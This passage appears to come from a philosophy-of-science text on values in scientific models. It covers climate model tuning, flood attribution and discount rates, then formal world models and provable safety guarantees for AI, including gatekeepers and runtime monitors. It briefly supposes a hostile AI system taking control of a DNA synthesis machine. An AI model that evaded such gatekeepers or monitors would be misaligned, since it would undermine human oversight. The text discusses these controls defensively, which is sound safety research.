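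*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) reports that the group then decided, in 2014, to tune the model's climate sensitivity down to about 3 degrees. The old model had already warmed more than the real world over the twentieth century, and the corrected one would have been worse, by about half a degree according to a later estimate. The modellers didn't want to solve this by putting the errors back. They discussed rejecting any version with a sensitivity above 4 degrees, and would probably have rejected one below 2.

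Measuring the sensitivity of a full model takes weeks or months. To get an estimate overnight, the group ran the atmospheric part of the model once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 degrees warmer. The most effective change was to make rising air mix faster with its surroundings, ten times faster in one early test. More moisture then stayed between about one and three kilometres up, where new cloud could make up for the cloud lost below. Other adjustments pushed the sensitivity back up to nearly 5 degrees before the group found a combination that gave about 2.8.

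The finished model tracks the observed warming very well, but this is weak evidence of its quality because the group was aiming for that match. The group could instead have kept the high sensitivity and added stronger aerosol cooling. Mauritsen and Roeckner tried this in a much simpler model and got about the right total warming, but its temperatures from the 1960s to the early 2000s were too low. So they had evidence against a sensitivity of 7 degrees, and did not reject it just because it looked alarming.

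The evidence was less clear about the exact target. A post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, accepts that a group can rule out such a high value but objects to tuning a model towards a specific one. Mauritsen and Roeckner reply that they changed the sensitivity only to match the temperature record better. They admit that the figure of 3 degrees came from the group's experience rather than a detailed calculation.

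A deliberate choice therefore lowered one of the model's most important results by more than 4 degrees. The modellers defend that choice on grounds of accuracy, and nothing in their account suggests that a moral or political value caused it. So it would be wrong to treat every influential judgement in a model as a hidden value judgement.

Social priorities could have mattered, though. The model had too little rain over tropical land, and almost the only setting that could increase it also raised the climate sensitivity. Another setting lowered the sensitivity but made the Arctic sea ice too thin. With only these two options, the group would have had to decide whether global temperature, tropical rain or Arctic ice mattered most, and people in the tropics might have chosen differently from people in Hamburg. But the modellers found an acceptable compromise by also adjusting low clouds. The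 case shows how a regional priority could change a global result, as Winsberg's argument requires, but it doesn't show that this happened.

### Whether modellers can foresee the effects

Schmidt has a different reason to doubt that values steer climate models. He gave it in reply to Winsberg at a climate science conference hosted by the Rotman Institute, which published an attendee's account of the exchange. He argued that cyclones in a model emerge from many simpler processes rather than being programmed in, so a modeller who wanted more of them, perhaps to alarm the public, would not know which number to change.

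The attendee thought Schmidt had mistaken an argument about responsibility for an accusation of bias. But Schmidt's reply suggests a better objection. Douglas holds that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong. If modellers can't trace how a choice about modelling clouds affects the model's cyclones and then public policy, they can't consider those consequences, so they can't have a duty to do so.

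The German case weakens this objection. Climate sensitivity also emerges from many simpler processes, yet the Hamburg group could find out overnight how a change affected it. The group also found a setting that made tropical land wetter, without understanding why it worked. When modellers can learn an effect by trial and error, it is reasonable to ask them to consider who might be harmed. But they can't test every regional result and every combination of settings, so Schmidt's point still applies to many choices.

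For those choices, his point supports Winsberg's argument. If nobody can trace how a decision about clouds affected cyclones, the modellers don't deserve blame for ignoring the effect, but nobody can correct for it.

The attendee thinks ethical and political values probably don't help to set individual parameters, but matter a great deal in deciding what kind of model to build. A modelling centre can spend money on finer detail, or on a range of simple and complex models that help people understand the climate. Someone planning for climate change may gain more from knowing what drives the jet stream than from a forecast of one city's cold days decades from now. This view fits the evidence from tuning fairly well. Values help to justify the broad design, but modellers can usually defend a particular mixing rate by how well it works.

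### Models that run hot

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that they can compare their results. The models' climate sensitivities ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 degrees in the fifth phase and from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees in the sixth, CMIP6. A 2020 assessment that combined several lines of evidence put the likely range for the real world at 2.6 to 3.9 degrees. CLEX (2021), an Australian research centre, counted 17 models above that range and five below it.

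The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0 degrees, with a best estimate of 3. In earlier reports, the IPCC had generally treated the models' temperature projections as equally plausible. *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange 2022) describes how the IPCC in 2021 combined the models with evidence from past climates, surface temperatures, ocean heat and detailed studies of physical processes, and judged that the "hot" models were probably too hot.

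The hot models do not seem to come from modellers who worried more about climate change. Mauritsen and Roeckner point to a widespread change in how models represent clouds outside the tropics. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) report in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* that the American model CESM2 has a sensitivity of 5.2 degrees and a version of the Norwegian model NorESM2 has one of 2.5, although their atmospheres are very similar. It would be hard to explain that gap by differences in the modellers' moral views.

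The main reason for discounting the hot models was also scientific, since some of them had warmed faster than the real world. How far to discount them is harder to settle. Dunne and colleagues, who helped plan the next phase, CMIP7, considered selecting models in advance to save computing time but decided against it. Many of the hot models do well on other measures, and two models can give similar temperatures but different rainfall. As scientists add more measures, the overall differences between models become less significant and any ranking becomes more arbitrary. Scientists have to say what a model is for before they can call it the best, and values then help to justify the choice.

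The risks of ignoring a hot model also depend on the user. UKESM's *Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6*, from the group behind one of the hot British models, describes sensitivities above 4.5 degrees as highly unlikely but possible, and keeps them as low-probability, high-impact futures. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the true figure is above 5 degrees. By the threshold formula, a city should prepare for it if being unprepared would be more than 19 times as bad as preparing for nothing. A city planning a sea wall might well judge that it would be, while a farmer choosing next year's seed can ignore the possibility. Both can use the same published range, so here the scientists can leave others to weigh the errors, much as Betz recommends.

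This works less well for local effects. A researcher who studies floods in one valley needs daily rainfall, which a global range of temperatures does not provide. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* says the IPCC's approach left this problem for people who study impacts. They have to take the rainfall from particular models, and if they include the hot ones, serious damage appears earlier. One remedy is to report what happens once the world has warmed by 2 degrees, regardless of when it does. The speed of a model's warming then matters much less, although its errors about rainfall remain.

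### The newest models

More observations have somewhat narrowed the disagreement about temperature. The transient climate response is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year. It is lower than the climate sensitivity because the deep ocean is still warming at that point. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) use temperatures up to 2024 to estimate the transient response at 1.81 degrees, with a 90 percent range of 1.28 to 2.33. The record heat of 2023 and 2024 raised the estimate only slightly.

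The tuned Hamburg model has a transient response of 1.84 degrees, almost exactly the new estimate. This suggests that the group was not far wrong to aim for a sensitivity of about 3 degrees in 2014. The match is not independent confirmation, however, because the modellers and Boardman's team both relied on the temperature record.

Modelling groups made the first CMIP7 simulations with the new emissions scenarios in spring 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026). Tuning is still a large part of the work. DKRZ's progress report *CAP7* reports that tuning accounted for most of the computing time the German contributors had used by late 2025.

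Machine learning is taking over some of this work. The hybrid model in *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) combines machine learning with automatic tuning to represent clouds better. Somebody still has to define a good result, even though an algorithm can try more settings than a person can. Suppose one group of settings gives a temperature error of 1 and a rainfall error of 3, while another gives 2 and 1. If both errors count equally, the totals are 4 and 3, and the algorithm selects the second group because its total is lower. If temperature counts three times as much, the totals are 6 and 7, and it selects the first. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* also argues that automatic methods in general still need people to define a good result, and adds that these methods at least force modellers to write their priorities down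 as numbers.

Evaluating climate models also requires choosing what to measure. A benchmark such as *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) cannot score every quantity, and developers are likely to work hardest on the ones it scores.

Machine learning could also weaken Winsberg's argument. An emulator is a fast statistical imitation of a climate model, trained on a limited number of the model's runs. It has the same flaws as the original, including any that came from old priorities. But it can estimate how the results would change under thousands of other settings, which would take far too long to test in the full model. Modellers could then report the range of results for the settings they might reasonably have chosen, or even correct for a particular choice, as the toxicologist did with the two stains. However, such an emulator can vary only the settings it was trained on, so it can't estimate what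 the model would have predicted if its builders had included a process they left out.

### Who is to blame for a flood

Scientists have two main ways to assess whether climate change was responsible for a destructive flood. In the risk-based method, they simulate the climate with and without human influence and compare how often such a flood occurs. If it occurs once in 100 years without human influence and once in 25 with it, climate change has made it four times as likely. In the storyline method, which Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd defended in 2015, they take the weather pattern as given and ask how much worse the warmer sea and air made the flood. Air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the same storm can drop more rain.

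The methods can seem to contradict each other. In September 2013, several days of extreme rain flooded the area around Boulder, Colorado. Martin Hoerling and colleagues used the risk-based method and concluded that climate change had probably made such rain less likely there. Trenberth's team doubted that the model Hoerling's team used could represent such an event properly, and pointed to the unusually warm sea off Mexico that had fed moisture into the storm.

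Critics of storylines, including the climate scientist Peter Stott, worried that a method based only on heat and moisture would always find a human contribution and might exaggerate it. In 2018, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian Naomi Oreskes replied that the usual method can miss real effects, because it assumes climate change had no effect unless there is strong evidence otherwise. In a 2020 paper with Winsberg, they argued that the choice between the methods can't be value-free, because people differ over which mistake is worse.

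A real effect could go unnoticed. Suppose climate change has doubled the frequency of a flood that used to come once in 100 years. A 50-year record would contain half a flood on average without the change and one flood with it. Even with the change, there is about a 37 percent chance of seeing no flood at all, so no statistical test could reliably detect the doubling from one river's record. Simulations can supply thousands of extra years, but they help only if the model represents such floods well, and Trenberth's team doubted that models did so for Boulder.

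Some of the conflict disappears once each side states its question in full. Storms like the one over Boulder could become rarer while each drops more rain, in which case both answers would be right. An insurer setting premiums needs to know how often floods will come, and an engineer replacing a culvert also needs to know how much heavier the rain will be. The value-free ideal has always allowed scientists to choose a question because people need the answer.

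The value-free ideal is harder to maintain when scientists report their results to the public. A newspaper can easily turn "We found no increase in the likelihood" into "climate change had nothing to do with it", or a storyline into "climate change caused the flood". Scientists who foresee either misreading have to decide how hard to guard against it, which requires some view of which misreading would do more harm. Values therefore help to justify both the choice of method and the way scientists report the result, and they can change what the public hears even if both teams calculate correctly.

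### An openly ethical parameter

Economists who compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from climate change use a parameter that many of them openly discuss as an ethical choice. The discount rate determines how much a future loss counts today. At a yearly rate *r*, a loss *L* that occurs *t* years from now has a present value of

*L* / (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a discount rate of about 1.4 percent, and the economist William Nordhaus used about 5.5 percent. A loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's, so someone using Stern's rate would be willing to pay about 53 times as much to prevent it. The difference in rates was a major reason Stern called for rapid cuts in emissions and Nordhaus for a more gradual start.

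Both rates come from a formula with three parts:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

The first part, *δ*, is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year further in the future. Stern set it at 0.1 percent, only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. The growth rate of consumption per person, *g*, matters because a dollar is worth less to a richer person, and *η* measures how quickly its worth falls as people grow richer. The table starts with Nordhaus's figures and replaces them with Stern's one at a time.

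| *δ* | *η* | *g* | Discount rate | Present value of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |

The last step, which doubles the present value, is a forecast of economic growth and involves no ethics. The other two steps multiply it by more than 26, and people disagree about whether choosing the figures for them is an ethical matter. Nordhaus picked his so that the rate would match actual returns on investment, which he regarded as a matter of fact. Stern's supporters answer that people not yet born can't take part in today's markets, and that using market returns to set how much their welfare counts is an ethical choice too. They seem right, since the returns are evidence of how people invest, not of what they owe their descendants.

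Of these cases, the discount rate is the one where values most clearly caused the choice, are needed to justify it, and changed the result. It is also the easiest to deal with, because it appears in a single line of the calculation, so anyone who disagrees with Stern can change it and see the new result within a minute. Nobody can do the same with the priorities of the many people who decided, over several decades, which parts of the climate their model should get right.

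## The case for a value-neutral world model, and the dispute over cautious bounds

On the separation view, all the value judgements in a proof of AI safety would be in the safety specification rather than the world model, so they would be as easy to find and change as a discount rate.

### Facts in one place and values in another

The rules of chess define which moves are possible, and they are the same whether a player wants White or Black to win. A value-neutral world model would similarly describe what could happen after each action, and people with opposite aims could share it.

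Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal definition that has this shape. In it, a world model *m* is a function that takes the current state of the world and an action:

*m*(state, action) = a set of probability distributions over (next state, observation)

The observation is whatever the AI system can detect of the new state. The safety specification is a separate function that takes the world model and the AI system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. Because *m* does not rank any state above another, two governments that disagree about acceptable risk could use the same *m* and require different numbers.

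Definition 3.1, the paper's less formal definition, divides the roles in the same way. Because the world model must cover everything relevant to the specification, the specification also determines how much detail the model needs. A model for screening DNA orders has to distinguish infectious sequences from harmless ones, but it can ignore the price of wheat. Defenders of the value-free ideal would accept this, since they have always let people choose research questions based on their values.

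The paper describes world models as a way to bring out the designers' assumptions, which may hold only some of the time, and does not call the world model value-neutral. It adds that developers in other safety-critical industries must state their assumptions so that regulators and the public can challenge any they do not find socially acceptable. People normally ask whether a purely factual assumption is true, so asking whether it is acceptable suggests that it also affects who bears a risk.

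In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) base their benchmark on the assumption that the world model is "a neutral, predictive resource" and a separate planner decides what to do. They do not set out to show this. They also accept that several formal descriptions of one situation may be reasonable, and they found that merely naming a country changed the models that AI systems wrote.

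A related design separates prediction from goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own, in which one component generates causal theories and another uses them to answer questions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a version in which a predictor estimates the consequences of a proposed action, and a later layer uses those estimates to weigh benefits against harms. This is close to Jeffrey's laboratory, which reports a probability and leaves the decisions to the physician and the vet. But even a predictor without goals can have learned a description of the world that omits something people care about, so it can still reflect its builders' priorities.

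### Why a world model might be neutral

One argument for the separation view is that experts can inspect a formal model. Winsberg complained that nobody can trace the effects of the thousands of old choices in climate models. A formal world model, by contrast, is supposed to be short and clear enough for experts to read, and an auditor who finds a dubious assumption can change it and run the proof again. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the world model to be easier to inspect than the AI system itself, much as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

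However, an auditor can inspect only what a model includes. The model behind the Thule radar left out the moon, so an auditor reading it would have found no statement about the moon to check. An explicit assumption can also depend on a value judgement, as the choice of discount rate does.

A stronger argument is that if designers could derive the model from physical laws, it would not depend on anyone's preferences. Physics comes near the top of the paper's ranking of world models.

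| Level | What the designers use as a world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the AI system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can see inside |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes scientists' own models seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
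| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

Neutrality depends on the experts at Level 3 and on physics at Level 4. According to the paper, physics is complete enough for this purpose as long as the specification also keeps the system within the conditions where current theories are accurate. Checking a water pump, for example, doesn't require a theory of quantum gravity. The obstacle is the enormous amount of computation needed to model a pump from its particles. The paper suggests doing this in stages, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

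Level 5 assumes nothing about the world and is therefore perfectly neutral, but very little can be proved at that level. For example, no proof could show that a laboratory's orders make nobody ill, because sequences that are harmless in our world are deadly in some possible worlds.

Designers can also mix levels in one system, using strong models of its sensors and weaker models of the people around it. This matters for neutrality because people rarely argue about the parts that can be settled with physics.

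The paper answers the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions. A team that tests an AI system by trying to make it misbehave, for example, assumes that later users won't be much more inventive. A world model makes such assumptions explicit. The paper also argues that if nobody can build a model good enough to prove a system safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by any other method. This is a fair defence against the charge that formal models assume too much, but it doesn't address whether the assumptions are neutral. The comparison with testing is also limited, because testers don't usually call their results a guarantee.

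The separation view is most convincing in closed domains, where people built nearly everything the model has to describe. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one, but without certain kinds of security flaw. The world model only has to define which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The text of a program describes it completely, so the model doesn't need the kind of approximation used for clouds or extrapolation used for dose curves. However, when the program runs on a real machine, its behaviour may also depend on things outside the text.

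### Accurate without being exact

Outside closed domains, designers can't describe everything precisely. The proposal requires only a sound overapproximation, which doesn't have to specify which of the behaviours it allows will happen.

Suppose an AI system fills a tank 100 centimetres deep. Each minute it decides whether to run a pump that adds at most 10 centimetres. The world model records the water level only as low (below 40), middle (40 to just under 80) or high (80 or more).

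Water at 45 centimetres may rise to 53, which is still in the middle state, while water at 75 may rise to 83, which is high. The model therefore has to allow the middle state both to stay middle and to become high. The model is a sound abstraction if every step the real water can take has a matching step in the model. More formally, the states you reach by translating the real level into a model state and then taking every step the model allows must include every state you could reach by letting the water move first and then translating.

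With this crude model, the designers can prove that the tank never overflows if the pump runs only in the low and middle states, because the water starts each minute of pumping below 80 and ends it below 90. They don't need to know how fast the pump will run on a given day. Pumping for one minute at 85 would also be safe, but the verifier has to reject it because the model does not distinguish 85 from 95, where the same minute could cause a flood.

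The model also allows the pump to add any amount of water from 0 to 10 centimetres, without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to hold for every amount in that range. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it for people, because nobody can model people both accurately and intelligibly. The model would give each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would check the specification against every one.

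Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, defended this approach against critics in 2025. She argued that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 12 or 49. Formal methods researchers call a model sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. A safety proof needs a sound model, but the model doesn't have to be complete.

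Her most ambitious example is screening DNA orders for viruses. Predicting the course of an infection would take an impossible amount of measurement and computing, but showing that a virus can't infect people might take much less. Scientists would pair each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the two could help the virus enter. If no pair could, the virus can't infect people. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres, rather than a whole body.

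Ammann acknowledges that the test would also block some useful gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. She suggests reducing this loss by developing antibodies against each protein that the screen flags and refusing only the orders for which no antibody works. Scientists can't yet do any of this at the scale she has in mind.

Even if the screen worked perfectly, it would be sound only for human infection. A toxin can kill without infecting anyone, and a virus could destroy the rice harvest without entering a human cell. Whether the model should include rice depends on which harms the specification covers, so someone has to consider harm to rice before anyone can assess whether the model is cautious about it.

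### What caution costs

A model that allows a wider set of behaviours misses fewer hazards, but it also makes the verifier reject more safe actions. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 orders, 20 of them dangerous, and compares three versions of its model.

| What the model treats as possibly infectious | Dangerous orders filled | Harmless orders refused |
|---|---|---|
| Close relatives of known human viruses | 4 | 30 |
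| Anything that could enter a human cell by a known route | 0 | 830 |
| Anything that nobody has shown to be harmless | 0 | 9,000 |

Replacing the known-virus model with the cell-entry model stops 4 more dangerous orders and refuses 800 more harmless ones. That is worth doing if filling a dangerous order is more than 200 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Most people would agree that it is, but this is still the kind of comparison that Rudner and Douglas described. Moving to the strictest model makes sense only for someone who suspects there are undiscovered routes into a cell and thinks guarding against them is worth another 8,170 refusals.

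A defender of the separation view can answer that a model is either sound or unsound. The known-virus model is wrong because it excludes things that can happen, and a true statement such as "this sequence might enter a cell" favours nobody. On this account, the specification causes the refusals by requiring proof of safety. This is a good reply. A strict overapproximation doesn't favour one kind of harm over another, because it includes every real behaviour, welcome or not. If the specification also counted untreated patients as harmed, the verifier might be unable to prove that either filling an order for gene therapy or refusing it was safe, and the people who wrote the specification would have to decide which requirement to relax.

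The reply is less successful when there are two sound models to choose from. Suppose the laboratory has the cell-entry model and enough money to refine one part of it this year. It could study the modified viruses that carry gene therapies, or the ones in vaccines for cattle. Either way, the model would remain sound and no dangerous order would pass, but the choice would decide whether patients or farmers had to wait. Neither version would contain anything false, so an audit for accuracy would not reveal that the laboratory had favoured one group. This is an example of what Harvard and Winsberg call representational risk. It also fits Winsberg's argument that models are best where their builders have worked hardest.

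The specification can help here by requiring the system to accept beneficial sequences as well as reject dangerous ones, as it does in the paper's DNA example. If it named gene therapies, the designers would have to keep refining the model until the verifier could approve those therapies. But somebody first has to notice that the refusals come from a coarse model and not from a real danger, and a patient whose hospital can't get a treatment may never learn that the model was the reason.

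A modeller who widens a range until it must contain the truth is hedging much as scientists do when, on Betz's account, they weaken a claim until nobody can reasonably doubt it. But scientists who hedge leave the decision to someone else. An official who reads that warming will probably be between 2.5 and 4 degrees can give more weight to the middle of the range, or ask the scientists what they really expect. A verifier has to treat every behaviour in a nondeterministic model alike, however far-fetched, so when a modeller widens the set of behaviours, some actions become forbidden as a direct result.

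### Whether useful bounds are possible

Some critics think any model wide enough to be sound will be too wide to prove anything interesting. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintained the software-testing tool Hypothesis and is not hostile to formal methods, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part design has only moved the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time listing what they are worried about and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen. He has since dismissed the idea that designers could find sound overapproximations tight enough to be useful.

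DNA screening is his example of overreach. He says about 40 percent of the RNA in the human body is still unidentified, and he thinks proving a sequence safe for people would take roughly a thousand years of progress in biology. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar case in more detail. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, and an infection can take years to show its effects.

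Dickson's figures rule out exact prediction, but a commenter on the essay objected that the proposal involves answering much narrower questions. Ammann's membrane test is an example. An engineer can establish that a bridge will hold a lorry without predicting how each bolt will vibrate. The objection from unknown biology is harder to answer this way, because a bound covers every route to harm only if someone knows the routes or can show that they all pass through one place. The cell membrane may be such a place for viruses, but nobody has suggested one for harm in general.

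Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's co-authors, has given a more modest answer about his own earlier proposal for DNA machines. He said he meant for a biosafety board, not the machine, to work out which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else, even if a hostile AI system controls the order. That looks feasible, but it takes biology out of the formal model and returns it to the board, which has to decide how much evidence of safety to require before it adds a sequence to the list.

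The AI systems that worry people most are ones that could reliably carry out complicated plans. Dalrymple and colleagues make the bolder argument that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to do that, it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate model. This doesn't seem to follow. Verification needs a model that covers every plan the system might choose, but an AI system could predict the results of one plan very well without anyone having such a model, let alone one that people can read.

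If designers took soundness literally, they could not prove that an electricity grid is safe. Suppose an AI system decides which power stations should run. If the model allows any one station to fail without warning, the schedule needs enough spare capacity to replace the largest. If any two can fail together, it needs more. All of them could in principle fail in the same hour, and a model that includes this possibility is sound, but no schedule is safe in it. To prove a schedule safe, the designers have to exclude something that could happen. How much they exclude depends partly on how they weigh blackouts against the cost of idle power stations.

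Defenders of the separation view can best respond by moving that judgement into the specification, which could read "no blackout as long as at most one station fails". The model could then allow every combination of failures. The proof would be true whatever anyone thought about blackouts, and the people who have to accept the condition could see it. Designers can treat many assumptions this way, which is a real advantage of formal methods. But this works only for assumptions they know they are making, and a specification that listed every simplification in the model as a condition would soon be as unreadable as a climate model.

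Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She thinks it suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. The broader research community has also been cautious. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

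### How much to trust the model

Since the model might be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to take this into account, and they give a simple formula for doing so. Let *ε* be the largest chance, at each step, that the real world does something the model does not allow. If the system takes *n* steps and the proof covers all of them, the probability that it meets the specification in reality is at least

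**(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>**

The model holds for the first step with probability at least 1 − *ε*, and for each later step with at least the same probability if it has held so far. Multiplying these probabilities over *n* steps gives at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This is a lower bound because a step outside the model may do no damage.

| *ε* | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
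| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

Over 1,000 steps, a model that is wrong at most once in 10,000 steps gives a guarantee of about 0.90, and one that is wrong at most once in 100,000 gives 0.99. A system that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. In a day it takes 86,400 steps, and even the better model guarantees only about 0.42. To guarantee 0.99 for the day, the designers would need an *ε* of roughly one in 8.6 million.

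Evidence for *ε* has to come from outside the model, because the proof concerns only what happens inside it. The obvious source is a trial in which the designers run the system and look for events that the model excludes. If they see none in *N* steps, they can rule out any *ε* large enough to make that result very unlikely. Setting (1 − *ε*)<sup>*N*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives *N* ≈ 3/*ε*. So at the 95 percent level, they need about 30,000 steps without such an event to support an *ε* of 0.0001, and 300,000 to support 0.00001. At the 99.9 percent level, they need about 69,000 and 690,000.

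Choosing between 30,000 and 69,000 steps raises Rudner's problem inside the world model. A longer trial delays a system that might be useful, while a shorter one makes it more likely that people will trust a bad model. The designers could follow Jeffrey and report their uncertainty instead of resolving it. If they are 95 percent sure that *ε* is at most 0.0001, they can multiply 0.95 by 0.905 and offer a guarantee of 0.86 over 1,000 steps. The public can then decide whether 0.86 is enough, so the designers don't have to weigh delay against danger.

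This works as long as the future resembles the trial, but often it won't, and the paper itself tells readers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. An opponent makes the problem worse. Someone who wants to order a pathogen will look for a sequence that the model gets wrong, and a million honest orders provide almost no evidence about whether such a sequence exists. The chance of error then depends on how clever the opponent is, which can't be measured by counting past steps.

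Recent work on learned world models supports the same caution. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that calibrating a model's probabilities cannot make up for a missing variable or a wrong structure, so conclusions about safety still depend on the assumptions behind them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter through memory, planning or later updates, and then persist.

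As a further defence, designers can monitor the AI system while it runs. A separate program compares what happens with what the model allows, and hands control to a simpler backup if the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. That seems unfair, since the guarantee holds only if the model is right, which is what the monitor checks. But the monitor can act too late if the accident itself is what reveals the error. Where measurements are noisy, someone must also decide how large a discrepancy should trigger the backup, because a lower threshold catches more real errors but interrupts a working system more often.

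The paper also suggests approving a system for a short period and then verifying it again. With an *ε* of 0.0001, this raises the guarantee from 0.905 over 1,000 steps to 0.990 over 100. But over ten periods of 100 steps, the guarantee falls back to 0.990<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.90, so repeating the proof doesn't help unless people also use the breaks to check the model against what has happened and correct it.

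### The turn towards software

The largest test of these ideas has moved towards the domain where neutrality is easiest to defend. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious science. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits. Candidates for the first demonstration included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. Every proof would depend on mathematical models, so teams of people would audit those models.

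By late 2025, AI was improving faster than the programme had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped a competition to fund specialised machine learning just before applications closed, because general AI systems would probably soon have most of the skills he had meant to pay for. He also wanted a result sooner, and feedback comes faster in software than in physical systems. His example was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now use.

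The programme then dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems. It is instead putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, makes cybersecurity the initial focus in the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. She adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

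None of these reasons concerns neutrality, so the change is not an admission that physical models are full of hidden values. Still, the programme's first results will come from a field where people wrote most of what the model describes. Earlier work in that field is encouraging. An American military programme built software from formally verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, among them a crewed helicopter.

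Software is not completely closed, either. Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were sound, but the models did not include that kind of attack. Designers can add it with extra work once they know about it, but they then have to decide which other attackers to take seriously. A bank and a video game company may reasonably decide differently. They can write the decision into the specification as a condition, as with the power stations, so the separation view should work best for software. A verified firewall would show that the view can succeed there, but would be weak evidence that it can succeed for grids, and weaker evidence for viruses.

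The revised thesis also shifts attention to the specifications and the assumptions around them, because trust now depends on these when AI systems can produce proofs quickly and a small, trusted program can check them. Ammann treats acceptable risk as a choice expressed in the specifications, and she thinks the people affected should help make it. The assumptions also need auditing, and she wants tools that reveal hidden ones.

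For scientific models in fields such as climate, epidemics and ecology, where the evidence is mixed and the causes uncertain, she thinks verification may have to aim at "consistency" rather than "correctness". In 1985, Smith recommended almost the same change of wording for all such proofs. The distinction matters for one of the examples in the 2024 paper, an AI system that would design ways to engineer the climate and prove them safe relative to a model of climate dynamics. Climate models with sensitivities of 2.5 and 5.2 degrees can both be consistent, and a plan that is provably safe in one could be disastrous in the other.

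## What formal world models contain: a driving rule and models written by AI

No one has yet built a formal world model of a whole city or a human body, but smaller ones exist. One of them tells driverless cars how much distance to keep. AI systems wrote several hundred others for a benchmark that appeared in November 2026. Whoever builds such a model has to decide at least:

- which objects, events and people it includes
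- how finely it distinguishes between them
- how far ahead it looks
- what values or limits its parameters have
- how much checking against the real world is enough before people rely on it

Engineers made choices like these long before anyone wanted to verify AI. Software for mapping terrain divides the ground into cells and gives each cell a height. A cell that is lower than all its neighbours is usually a rounding or sampling error, so the software raises it. The ecologists Jenkins and McCauley pointed out in 2006 that this also erases many small wetlands. The correction makes most maps more accurate, but a planner who uses a corrected map to decide where to build won't see those wetlands.

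Setting a threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. Some elderly people wear an alarm that detects a fall from a moment of weightlessness, then an impact, then stillness and a change of posture. If a light impact is enough to set it off, the wearer gets so many false alarms that they may stop using it. Knowing more about the physics of falling wouldn't settle where to put the threshold, because the device's purpose is the wearer's wellbeing.

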